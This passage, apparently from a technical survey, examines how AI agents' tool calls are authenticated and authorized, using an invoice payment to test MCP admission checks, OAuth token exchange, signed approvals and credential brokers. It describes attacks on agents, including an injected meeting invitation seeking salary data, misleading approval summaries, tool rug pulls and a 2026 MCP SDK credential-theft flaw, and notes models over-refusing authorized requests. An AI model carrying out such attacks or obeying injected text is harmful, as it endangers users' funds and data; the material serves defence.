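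How much this proves depends on the registered conditions. If the only conditions are a user account and a file path, anyone who can replace the file at that path gets the tool's identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists stronger signals that a system could require first, including software integrity measurements, records of where the software came from, and evidence from protected hardware. The draft doesn't require any particular signal and leaves the choice to each deployment according to risk.

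WIMSE, a working group at the internet standards body IETF, is writing a more general version of this approach. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) builds it from a trust domain, an identifier and a credential. A trust domain is a group of systems under common security rules, and an identifier has meaning only within its domain. A test copy of Invoice Pay in one domain therefore can't be mistaken for the production copy in another, even if the rest of the identifier is the same. The credential can be a certificate or a Workload Identity Token, which Campbell's draft defines as a signed token that binds a public key to the workload's identity. The workload must prove that it holds the matching private key, so someone who copies the token can't use it without that key.

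Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and other documents relevant to agent identity and rated only one entry, SPIFFE with WIMSE, as available for production use. That seems fair for SPIFFE, but WIMSE's architecture was still a draft in July 2026. They also say the main limitation of workload identity is that it authenticates "the container and not the content". It can prove that a trusted process is making a request, but it can't guarantee what the process will do next.

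Workload identity is most useful for tools that the company runs itself. If Example Software hosts Invoice Pay on its own machines, Example Software registers the conditions and signs the identity documents. The company can verify those signatures, but it has to trust that Example Software chose good conditions and applied them.

### Admitting a server from outside

Metere's *Attested Tool-Server Admission* is aimed at this situation, in which a host has to decide whether to use a server that someone else operates. Metere's company, Enclawed, ships the system in its own products, and the paper argues for making it part of MCP. The signed description that the server publishes is short. For Invoice Pay it might look like this:

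```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example-software.invoice-pay",
  "publisher": "Example Software",
  "version": "2.3",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-software-2026",
  "netAllowedHosts": ["pay.example"],
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The `clearance` field gives the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle, on a ranked scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The host has a trust root, which lists the public keys its operator chose beforehand and the clearance levels each key is valid for. In the stricter of Enclawed's two products, the host locks this list at startup so that an attacker can't add a key while the system runs.

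The host checks the document in this order and refuses at the first failure:

1. It fetches the document from a fixed location on the server and parses it.
2. It confirms that the document describes an MCP server and includes a signature and a key identifier.
3. It looks up the signer's key in the trust root.
4. It checks that the key has not expired.
5. It checks that this key may vouch for the clearance level in the document.
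6. It verifies the signature. Signer and host both arrange the fields in the same fixed order first, so that they work on identical bytes.
7. It checks that the server's clearance is at least as high as the call requires.
8. If the document lists permitted addresses, it checks that the server's address is among them.

The order of the checks seems to affect mainly how much work the host does and which reason it logs for a refusal, since every check has to succeed, although Metere calls the order security-relevant. The fifth check prevents a signer from promoting its own servers, because a valid signature from a key approved only for internal data can't admit a server for confidential data. The eighth prevents an attacker from using a copy of Invoice Pay's document on another server, but only if the document includes the optional address list. Without the list, a copied document would pass,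 and the host would have to rely on TLS and on how carefully the operator chose the keys.

After a refusal, the stricter version of the product blocks the connection, while the open version returns a warning and lets the host go ahead if it explicitly chooses to.

For each admitted server, the operator keeps a closed list of permitted tools. The host refuses any other tool before sending anything over the network, even if the server advertises it and the model tries to call it. The list for Invoice Pay might include `pay_invoice` but omit a function that changes account details. The host also repeats the clearance check at every call. Of the three records, the list fits better with authority than with identity, because it contains the operator's decisions about what the agent may use. It is a coarse form of authority, since it restricts which functions the agent may call but not the payees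 or amounts.

### Results and gaps

The system passed all 48 of its automated tests, 20 of which were adversarial. In these, the host refused 31 disguised tool names and admitted only the two names on the list. It also accepted two valid documents and rejected 12 invalid ones, each at the check expected to catch it. Metere then used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to generate 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 distinct forged documents as attacks. The host refused them all without sending anything over the network.

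The large number of attempts is weaker evidence than it seems. The host compares tool names exactly, so any string that isn't on the list fails in the same way, and a model without a trusted private key can't produce a valid signature however many times it tries. Metere makes a similar point, that a stronger model would only produce more inventive attempts for the host to refuse. The smaller test suite was arguably more useful, because its attacks, also written by a language model, exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied documents to addresses. Metere added the eighth check in response.

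The system was originally built to let Enclawed's agent use Google's Gmail server, but the eight checks don't run there because Google doesn't publish the document they require. According to Metere, other public MCP servers don't publish one either. The host relies instead on a locally signed extension that registers Google's address and a list of permitted tools. In a live test with Gmail, the host sent a permitted call to Google and blocked one that wasn't on the list. The list is useful protection against a misled model, but the evidence that the server belongs to Google is still its web address and TLS certificate.

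Metere acknowledges two gaps, in freshness and revocation, that matter for Invoice Pay. The signer's key can have an expiry date but the signed document can't, and the host has no online way to learn that an attacker has stolen a signer's key. So if Example Software withdraws version 2.3, the document for that version remains valid until the key expires or the operator removes the key from the trust root. None of the eight checks covers the version number, so a server could also keep presenting the document for 2.2 while running something else.

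The document contains no hash of the code or the tool descriptions either, so admission alone won't catch a rug pull. Metere leaves that to a separate monitor, which would record each tool's schema when it first observes the tool after admission and compare later versions with that record. Such a monitor would detect a new parameter in `pay_invoice`, but not new code behind an unchanged schema or a tool that was already malicious when first observed.

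### Why a verified tool may still be unsafe

Even with these gaps closed, the checks would establish only where a tool came from and whether it has changed. A publisher can use its genuine key to sign software that is malicious or seriously flawed. Metere explicitly excludes the case where an admitted server misbehaves within its permitted tools, and leaves that problem to other controls.

Authenticated programs can also misrepresent what they do. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis of A2A, a protocol through which agents find one another and delegate work. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, and a malicious agent could attract most of the work by exaggerating on its card, without faking its identity. A tool description could be exaggerated in the same way, and a signature would prove only who wrote it. *AgentDID* proposes that agents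 answer a fresh challenge about their current state before each interaction. This could expose outdated claims, but it doesn't test whether the agent is malicious.

Verifying a tool's identity also does not establish whether the tool may act. In the design that Salowey and colleagues describe, the receiving program therefore authenticates the caller first and then decides separately whether to allow each request.

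## How can it be shown that an action was permitted?

Before paying Example Supplies 180 euros, the provider needs evidence that the company wanted the payment. Neither the tool's identity nor the `tools/call` message provides that evidence, so it has to come from the authority record.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for a record that limits the operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation for one task. For the invoice, the full record might look like this.

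| Question | Entry in AU-311 |
|---|---|
| Who grants it? | The employee who approved the invoice, under the company rule for approvals up to 500 EUR |
| To whom? | The company's expense assistant |
| Which operation? | One payment |
| On which object? | The company's account at the payment provider |
| Within what limits? | At most 180.00 EUR, to the account on file for Example Supplies |
| For what task? | Settling invoice 2026-0417 |
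| Until when? | Payment or 30 April, whichever comes first |
| May the recipient pass it on? | To any accepted version of Invoice Pay, and no further |

The record cites the company rule because an employee's approval is invalid if the employee had no right to give it. The account number should come from the company's own supplier file, because copying it from the invoice would let the sender of the invoice decide part of what was permitted.

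### From scopes to structured requests

An OAuth scope is a short label, such as `payments.write`, that describes what an access token allows. Scopes work well for permissions that stay the same from one request to the next. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, contrasts read access to a user's profile, which suits a scope, with a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant, which is too specific for one.

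*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the operator, such as `transfer`, from its operands, such as 100 dollars and Bob. A scope covers only the operator. A bank could define narrower scopes such as `transfer_up_to_500`, but the number of scopes would grow with every combination of payee and amount. A scope also can't cover an amount that nobody knows yet, as in "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase".

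Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, lets a client send a structured object. For the invoice it could be:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "180.00"},
  "creditorName": "Example Supplies",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "..."},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2026-0417"
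}
```

This covers the operation, the amount, the payee and the invoice number. RAR also has five optional fields that any API can use, for locations, actions, types of data, a resource identifier and privilege levels. None is meant to record the task, the employee's right to approve, or whether the recipient may pass the permission on. A payment provider could add such fields to its own type, but a client can't add them alone because the authorization server must refuse an object with unknown fields.

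Permissions are hard to compare because APIs can define their own types. Permission to write might include permission to read in one API but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore offer no general method for deciding which of two requests would grant less access, so an issuer needs separate code for each type. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, adds that RAR has no standard way to describe a type to a new client, so the parties have to settle the details privately. The draft proposes that servers publish the descriptions.

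Sharma and colleagues object instead that RAR still needs a separate grant for each call, and so leads back to asking the user about every step. This matters little for one invoice but more for a task with ten payments, some of which depend on the results of others.

### Who approved it, and what did they see?

With RAR, the provider relies on the authorization server to have obtained the employee's consent. If the employee signs the approval, other parties can check it for themselves.

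European payment rules require the code that a payer enters for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that a change to either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. In the paper's system, a gateway that the agent can't reach turns the proposed call into a fixed description and shows it on the user's phone. The phone signs a hash of the description with a passkey, a private key stored on the device, and the gateway runs only the call it stored.

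But the part of the phone that signs doesn't display what it is signing, so the user sees whatever the approval page shows. If the agent writes that text, the user may approve a misleading summary. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers. In one case the agent had added a hidden recipient to an email. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, but refused it when trusted software generated the description from the call. Across the tests, the trusted description raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how well a busy employee would do.

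Few companies could use such approvals as evidence today. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and found none that produced an approval record a third party could verify. In four of the eight runtimes where they could test it, the call could change after approval. Surapani and colleagues point out that even a valid signature proves only that someone used a key, not that the person intended the particular effect.

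### Passing a permission down the chain

An approval may pass through several hands before anything happens. Surapani and colleagues call each of them a principal, meaning any party whose authority or accountability matters to the call, and arrange them in five layers:

- The user, whose request is the source of the authority. Here this is the employee.
- The operator, which configures the agent, sets its policies and supplies its credentials. Here this is the company.
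- The main agent, which is the expense assistant.
- Any sub-agents to which the main agent hands part of the work, such as one that only reads invoices.
- The tools and services at the end, which are Invoice Pay and the payment provider.

The permission should stay the same or shrink at each step, so a sub-agent authorized only to read invoices shouldn't be able to pay them. Real systems can be more complicated than this list, since one agent may split a task among several others and later merge their results.

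Each step can be recorded in a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about a person or thing that others can check with the signer's public key. This is one of several possible methods, and the statement can contain almost any claim, including a budget. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) uses such credentials to prove who an agent is, and puts the permissions in a chain of signed tokens. In its example, a user gives a coordinating agent a budget of 5,000 dollars for a trip to Paris and allows it to delegate. The coordinator gives a flight agent 1,500 dollars and permission to hold seats but not buy them. Once the user accepts the whole plan, the coordinator replaces the hold-only tokens with ones that permit spending. A booking service can follow the signatures back to the user and check that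 no agent passed on more authority than it had.

The difficulty of that last check depends on the subject. Comparing two budgets is easy, but only someone who knows the airline's system can tell whether one kind of booking permission includes another. Grants that are each within the limit can also exceed it together. If the coordinator gave 1,500 dollars each to agents for flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport, every grant would be below 5,000 dollars but the total would be 6,000, and a hotel that examined only its own chain wouldn't notice. Surapani and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials immature for agents, because organizations haven't settled whose credentials to trust, how to revoke them or how to interpret the policies in them.

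Information takes a different route from authority, and Surapani and colleagues map the two separately. The employee's authority passes through the assistant to Invoice Pay. The supplier's message reaches the assistant through the mailbox tool and may supply an argument for `pay_invoice`. The mailbox is on both maps because the assistant reads it with the employee's permission.

In their worked example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The system refuses the resulting calls because the user granted only permission to read the calendar, so it doesn't have to recognize the text as malicious. (It also records where the arguments came from, which allows a further check.)

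### A tool on the menu is not a permitted call

A company can also write a general rule and have software apply it to each call. CapiscIO's *MCP Tool Authority and Evidence* (2026), a vendor's draft for calls within a single organization, has the MCP server compare the agent's identity, the tool's name and the action with a policy. The server runs the tool only if the result is ALLOW, and logs every attempt. The company can change such a rule without collecting new approvals. But the required log fields don't include the person who wanted the action or the task it served, so the log would show that a rule allowed the payment, but not that an employee approved the invoice.

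The draft doesn't require a check on the amount or payee either. Without such a check, a rule does little more than the list of available tools that most agent software already has. Mellafe Zuvic, whose audit found no default check on argument values in three agent packages, also traced what each package does after the model chooses a call and before the call runs.

- LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but the value such a function returns doesn't stop it.
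- LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists, then runs it with the model's arguments. If there is no such tool, the model gets a "not found" message and nobody gets a security alert.
- Stripe's toolkit restricts the available actions and relies on an API key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model chose.

So once `pay_invoice` is on the list, 180 euros to Example Supplies and 18,000 euros to a stranger are equally acceptable by default.

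Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks the values. It refuses a call if the tool isn't listed, if an argument such as the payee isn't on an approved list, if the amount is above a ceiling, or if the call needs protection against repetition but lacks it. It also refuses if the check fails to run properly. ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set, and all 29 that a language model devised over 40 rounds using the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was the value "not a number", which the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch. The tests are small, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present them as proof that the check can't be bypassed.

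ScopeGate's ceiling doesn't show that a payment was approved. With a ceiling of 500 euros, ScopeGate would allow a payment of 499 euros to a listed supplier for an invoice that nobody had seen. Sharma and colleagues likewise argue that an agent asked to pay 100 dollars isn't entitled to pay 499 just because its spending limit is 500. The company needs both the rule that limits what employees can approve and the record of what they approved.

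### What the 2026 review finds missing

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and derived seven requirements for authorizing agents. They rated how well ten groups of mechanisms, such as OAuth, workload identity and sandboxing, meet each requirement.

| Requirement | What it demands | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Attribution | Every call leads back to a verified chain of principals | Tracing the chain across organizations |
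| R2: Explicit delegation | The permission specifies operations, resources, recipients, time, depth and purpose | A form of the user's task that a service can check |
| R3: Attenuation | Nobody passes on more than they received | A way to verify this between systems with different vocabularies |
| R4: Aggregation | The task limits what an agent can learn by combining permitted calls | Any mechanism that sets such a limit |
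| R5: Time | Permission ends with the task, and people can cancel it early | Cancellation that reaches sub-agents and pending calls |
| R6: Enforcement | An independent component checks each call before it runs | A standard that covers every framework |
| R7: Audit | Tamper-resistant records lead back to a person | Matching records across organizations without exposing private data |

R4 is the least satisfied requirement, and the only one for which no group of mechanisms rated better than "partial". An assistant with permission to read a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts could work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Checking each call separately won't prevent this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which permitted actions combine to do something the user had forbidden. Its system shows the reviewer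 what the next action would complete. When the system could also block actions, it sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects.

Surapani and colleagues also applied the requirements to MCP with OAuth 2.1, to Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and to an imagined workflow between two companies. None of the three met any requirement completely, and all three got the lowest rating for R3 and R4. The main reason is that the components pass along a credential but not the task it is for. The ratings are the reviewers' judgments of published documents, so they may miss mechanisms that companies use privately.

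### Who turns a request into a permission?

The missing piece under R2 is probably the hardest to supply. "Pay this invoice" is unusually easy to turn into a record, because the invoice contains a payee, an amount and a number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the more typical request "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, which airports are acceptable or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

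Current models aren't good at judging whether each call is permitted, so they are a poor substitute for the record. *SudoBench* (2026) gave ten models pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. On the pairs that involved a confused deputy, a list of permissions raised the average success rate from 4.9% to 51.8%, so the models still failed almost half the time. Many of the remaining errors came from excessive caution. In another group of tests, models given information about the source of a request handled 91.2% of the unauthorized requests correctly, but only 58.0% of the authorized ones.

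It seems better to translate the request into permissions once, before work begins, and leave the checking to ordinary software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that developers usually have a language model do the translation and don't validate the result. A correct translation would give the same answer as the original request in every situation the system could reach, but nobody can test that directly when the request is ambiguous. Surapani and colleagues also warn that if the agent's own model writes the permission, planted text that misleads the model can widen the permission too. Mellafe Zuvic avoids this by forbidding any model output in ScopeGate's settings, even indirectly, so people have to write them.

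In Sharma and colleagues' design, each service translates the user's task itself instead of relying on the agent. The service receives the original task, and its own language model turns it into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then works out which calls the service should expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account and Citi reports a balance of 400 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 100 dollars to Citi but asks the user before accepting one of 101 dollars.

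Sharma and colleagues tried this on 100 tasks. In the original wording, 71 ran without a question to the user. All 100 did after the researchers rewrote the other 29 to fill in missing details. For example, one original task was to update a rent payment, and the new version specified the amount, 1,200. The system also questioned all 634 test calls that departed from the tasks. This is a strong result for precise requests, but for the 29 rewritten tasks a person had already done the difficult part by filling in the details. The researchers treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that users review every task carefully before submitting it.

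Models have the same difficulty with access policies for whole organizations. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that interpreting the request is harder for a model than writing the policy code. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and conventional software builds the policy from the forms. A model then translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews any doubtful rules before the policy takes effect.

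That review takes time, and people who face too many prompts tend to grant more than they should. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions. None fully combined low user effort, formally defined policies and predictable enforcement. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 often either prompted the user frequently or relied on an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

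Templates could help with routine tasks, though Surapani and colleagues note that they make checking easier but reduce flexibility. For an invoice, the company's software could take the account number from the supplier file, leaving the employee only a few lines to check. A request like "Sort out this month's bills" doesn't fit a template, so the employee would have to approve each payment separately or give the assistant a broader permission.

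## How is a credential issued to a tool, and who should issue it?

When the employee approves the invoice, AU-311 goes on file, but Invoice Pay still has no credential that the payment provider accepts. The steps below combine parts that various sources describe into a possible procedure for issuing one.

1. Invoice Pay presents its workload identity document to the issuer and signs a fresh random value with the matching private key. The issuer matches the document to ID-17 and checks that the company hasn't blocked version 2.3.
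2. Invoice Pay requests a token to pay 180.00 EUR to Example Supplies and cites AU-311. The issuer looks up AU-311 in the company's own store, because a copy from the tool could be forged or out of date.
3. The issuer compares the request with the record. The payee and amount must match, the approval must be unused and unexpired, and the employee must have had the right to give it. The record must also let the assistant pass the permission on to this tool.
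4. If everything matches, the issuer creates a token that works only at the payment provider and expires at 10:07.
5. The issuer writes IS-9042 to its log and then hands over the token. If it crashes between the two, the log has an entry for a token that nobody received, which is harmless. The opposite order could leave a working token with no entry.

If the token gets lost on the way, the issuer can make another, and both may work for a few minutes. The provider should therefore accept only one payment per approval number.

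| Party | What it handles | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function list, the invoice text, the arguments and the result | Any token or key |
| Host | The model's call and the host's own token for Invoice Pay | The payment token |
| Invoice Pay | The call, the host's token, its own private key and the payment token | The issuer's signing key |
| Issuer | The identity document, AU-311 and its signing key | The conversation |
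| Payment provider | The payment token, the payment details and the issuer's public key | The host's token and the conversation |

Keeping secrets out of the model's prompt isn't enough if the model can steer a program that holds them. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps secrets out of everything that model output can influence, including the software that schedules tool calls, MCP-style tool clients, and any memory the agent can read. MCP's usual arrangement doesn't meet this standard, because the host's client component holds an access token. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages for agents) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them.

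### Exchanging a token instead of forwarding it

The payment token should be issued by either the company, which knows what its employees approved, or the payment provider, which controls the account. The provider makes the final decision, because a token is useless unless the provider trusts whoever signed it. Example Software shouldn't issue the token, because it knows nothing about the company's approvals. Invoice Pay shouldn't either, because it would be approving its own requests.

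*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines OAuth's standard for token exchange, in which a program gives an authorization server one token and gets back another. In its main example, a front-end service receives a user's token and needs to call a back-end service. The front end sends the user's token to the authorization server, authenticates with its own password, and gives the address of the back-end service. The server returns a token that works at that address for one minute.

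The submitted token can also come from a different issuer. So the company's issuer could sign a statement about the employee, and the provider's authorization server could exchange that statement for a payment token under the provider's own rules.

The request must include a `subject_token`, which represents the party on whose behalf the program is asking. It may include an `actor_token`, which represents the party that will do the acting. With both, the server can issue a token that names both parties. For the invoice, the relevant part might be:

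```json
{
  "sub": "employee-204",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-pay",
    "act": { "sub": "expense-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The employee is the subject, and Invoice Pay is the current actor. The inner `act` records that the expense assistant handled the task earlier. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the token would identify only the employee.

The standard forbids the provider from using the history in the inner `act` to make access decisions, so if the company stops trusting the expense assistant, the issuer has to refuse the exchange. A second field, `may_act`, helps the issuer decide by listing in the employee's token who may act for her.

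The issuer should also authenticate whoever requests the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

Token exchange doesn't replace AU-311, because the `subject_token` shows only whom the tool acts for. The standard also lets the server decide whether to name the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across token types. The draft, an individual proposal, would give every token separate fields for the registered application, the person who authorized the action and the party carrying it out.

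MCP forbids Invoice Pay from forwarding the host's token to the provider, although that would be simpler. If the provider accepted such tokens, anyone holding the host's token could go straight to the provider and bypass Invoice Pay's maximum amount and list of suppliers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the provider's logs could attribute the request to the wrong party, and that an attacker who broke into one service could reuse its tokens at others. Invoice Pay could comply with MCP by requesting a payment token purely in its own name, but the provider would then not learn which employee was behind the payment.

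Token exchange helps only if the new token is narrow. A request that names two services and two permissions covers both permissions at both services, so a tool that needs to read a mailbox and make a payment should get two tokens. The issuer also has to limit each token to the service named in the request. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes a failure to do so in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. FastMCP's login component issued tokens for a general base address instead of the server the client had named.

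### A broker that keeps the real key

Token exchange doesn't help if the payment provider accepts only a standing API key. The company can instead give the key to a broker, a program that makes the payment and returns only the result. A simple broker has the same weakness as Hardy's compiler, because it may use its key for anyone who asks.

SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, requires a signed approval that covers one exact operation. During setup, the broker, which Yu and colleagues call a custodian, encrypts the payment key under a storage key. It then encrypts the storage key under a third key, which only the employee's passkey can produce, and erases the unencrypted copies. After that, the custodian can't read the payment key without the employee's help.

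1. Invoice Pay prepares its ordinary request to the provider, with a harmless reference where the payment key would go.
2. The custodian turns the request into a fixed description, *o*, of the action, its limits, its expiry and the number of permitted uses. It sends *o* to the employee's device with a fresh random value, *r*.
3. The device displays the description. If the employee approves, her passkey signs

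   β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

   where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the values end to end. The label is a fixed text that keeps anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose.
4. In the same step, the passkey produces the value from which the device derives the third key. The device sends this key and the signature to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
5. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks the expiry, recomputes β from the description it received, and verifies the signature. If somebody has changed the amount from 180 to 1,800 euros, H(o) is different and verification fails.
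6. The custodian decrypts the payment key, sends the request to the provider, and returns the result to Invoice Pay.

An attacker who controls the agent or the tool can still propose a payment but never gets the key. The provider doesn't have to change anything because it receives an ordinary API request.

Yu and colleagues compared SUDP with ten other arrangements, including plain bearer tokens and several credential brokers. By their own ratings, none of the ten fully binds an approval to one operation. In their test, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used software in place of the passkey and ran on one machine, so these times cover the computation but not the time a person needs to read and approve the operation.

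That time is probably the main drawback. The employee can reduce it by signing a standing grant that covers many uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk patterns such as reading an inbox. The custodian then has to keep the third key for as long as the grant lasts, and the security proofs apply only if nobody breaks into the custodian's memory during that time.

The proofs also assume that the description includes every detail that affects the payment. If it left out the supplier's account number, an attacker could change the number without invalidating the signature. And if the employee approves a harmful payment that the device displays correctly, the custodian will carry it out.

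### How an MCP client finds the right issuer

The host needs its own token before it can call Invoice Pay, and its client component may never have dealt with that token's issuer. The July 2026 revision of MCP sets out how the client should find the issuer.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires each protected tool server to publish a document that lists at least one authorization server. The tool server can give the document's address when it rejects a request without a token, or put the document at a standard location. The client chooses an authorization server from the list and fetches that server's metadata, which contains the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens.

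A malicious tool server can put anything it likes in the first document, so the client has to make several checks.

- The issuer named in the metadata must be identical to the one whose address the client used to fetch it. If a document from `attacker.example` claims to describe `honest.example`, the client must reject it.
- Before opening the login page, the client must record the expected issuer. When the authorization server sends back its response, the client compares the issuer named there with the recorded one, character by character. If they differ, Model Context Protocol forbids the client even to display the error message that came with the response.
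- The client must store any registered password or similar credential under the name of the issuer that supplied it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), if the tool server switches to a different issuer, the client must register again and must not reuse the old credential.
- The client must name the tool server in its request for a token, and the tool server must reject tokens meant for any other service.

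The second check prevents a mix-up attack, in which a client deals with several authorization servers and an attacker who controls one of them tricks the client into sending that server a code or token from an honest one. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers should name themselves in their responses but don't have to. If a server neither names itself nor has advertised that it will, the client proceeds without this check. According to Model Context Protocol, a later revision is expected to make the name compulsory.

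Clients can avoid registered passwords by using a web address as their identifier, with a public description of the client at that address. The same identifier works with any issuer, so changing issuers doesn't require a new registration. This is now the preferred method in MCP, over the older one in which a client registered automatically with each server.

Most of these rules developed gradually. Early versions of MCP let a client fall back on default login addresses if it found no metadata. According to Descope, an identity vendor, this practice ended in June 2025. Lauber (2026) proposed the check on responses in March 2026. The November 2025 revision had only encouraged that check, according to Dissanayaka (2026) in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists six changes to authorization in the July revision and says none introduces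 a fundamentally new concept. OAuth systems had used the same ideas for years.

### The September 2026 flaw

News emerged in September 2026 that MCP's official Python software kit hadn't made all the necessary checks. Citing the maintainers' advisory, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious tool server could make a client send its login credentials to an attacker.

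Suppose the expense assistant's host uses this kit and holds a client secret, a long-lived password it uses to log in to the company's real authorization server. An employee connects the currency converter from an unknown publisher. When the host requests the login address, the converter's server could return the address of an authorization server that the attacker runs. It could also return metadata that names the company's real server but gives the attacker's address for collecting tokens. felixbillieres, a security researcher, describes an attack of the second kind, in which the user sees a genuine login page from a company such as Google or GitHub and has no reason to be suspicious.

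After the login, the host sends the attacker its client secret, the temporary code that it should have exchanged for a token, and the one-time proof meant to make a stolen code useless. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, showed that an attacker could then get a valid token from the real authorization server. The attack didn't need a login for clients that run without a person present.

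Binding credentials to their issuer would have stopped the first version of the attack, because the host would have had no secret to send to an unfamiliar server. Checking the metadata would have stopped the second. The comparison at the end of the login wouldn't have, because the response came from the company's server, and the host had recorded that server's name. Model Context Protocol warns that the comparison gives no protection if the recorded name came from an unvalidated source. The kit's history supports this. Zuplo, a software vendor, found the comparison in the kit's newer code but not in version 1.29.0, and versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 still had the flaw.

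The maintainers released fixed versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, on 7 September, about six weeks after the specification that required these checks. For clients that run without a person, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", so the developer must specify which issuer the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 emits a warning about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. The Hacker News also advises developers to delete stored registrations once, because the old ones aren't tied to an issuer, and to replace any secret that an untrusted server may have received.

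### If an attacker takes over the issuer

An attacker with the client secret can request tokens as one application, while an attacker who controls the issuer can create tokens for every tool without looking up an authority record. The company has replaced many standing keys with one service whose compromise would do more damage than the theft of any one key. This is a serious objection, and the fact that one service is easier to guard than dozens of configuration files only partly answers it. Many companies already run a central login system with a similar risk, so for them the added risk may be modest.

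To limit the damage, the company could sign payment tokens with one key and calendar tokens with another, on different machines. The provider would trust only the payment key, so someone who stole the calendar key couldn't use it to pay anyone. Protected hardware can also sign tokens without releasing the key. That prevents an attacker from stealing the key, but not from using it while they control the issuer.

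The company can also restrict what each key may grant, much as Metere's trust root sets a clearance level for each signer. These limits must be kept where the issuer can't change them. For example, if the provider itself refuses payments over 500 euros or to unlisted suppliers, a compromised issuer can't bypass those limits.

The provider could limit the issuer more strictly by requiring the employee's own signature on the payment as well as the issuer's token. The issuer could then no longer invent an approval. But the provider would have to keep a current list of the public keys of the company's approvers, which is a lot to ask of a payment company with thousands of customers.

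Logs help by making misuse visible. In a tamper-evident log, each entry affects a hash that outsiders can keep, so nobody can later alter or remove an entry unnoticed. If the provider also refuses any token without a log entry, an attacker can't use the issuer without leaving a record. A person or program, preferably outside the issuer's control, still has to compare the entries with the authority records, and by then an attacker may have already done damage with a five-minute token.

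Public logs of this kind already exist for software releases. PyPI's *MCP Python SDK* page links version 1.29.1 to an entry in Sigstore, a public log of software signatures, and shows which service issued the publisher's token and which automated process used it. This is good evidence of where the release came from, but no record of origin could have revealed the September flaw, which version 1.29.1 was the last release in its line to contain.

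A broker such as SUDP's custodian is a similar target. Stealing its disk yields only encrypted data, which is an improvement on an ordinary password store. But an attacker who controls the running custodian can wait for the next approved operation, when the custodian decrypts the whole store. Approving one payment of 180 euros could therefore expose every key in it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't prevent this and recommend running the custodian in protected hardware.

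## What does a capability token contain, and how is it checked and narrowed?

No standard defines what a capability token for AI tools must contain. The example below shows what the issuer might create for the payment of 180 euros. It mostly follows the format for agents that Niyikiza (2026) proposes in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, with two added fields, `aud` and `max_uses`.

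```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.company.example",
  "jti": "IS-9042",
  "iat": 1776679320,
  "exp": 1776679620,
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "max_uses": 1,
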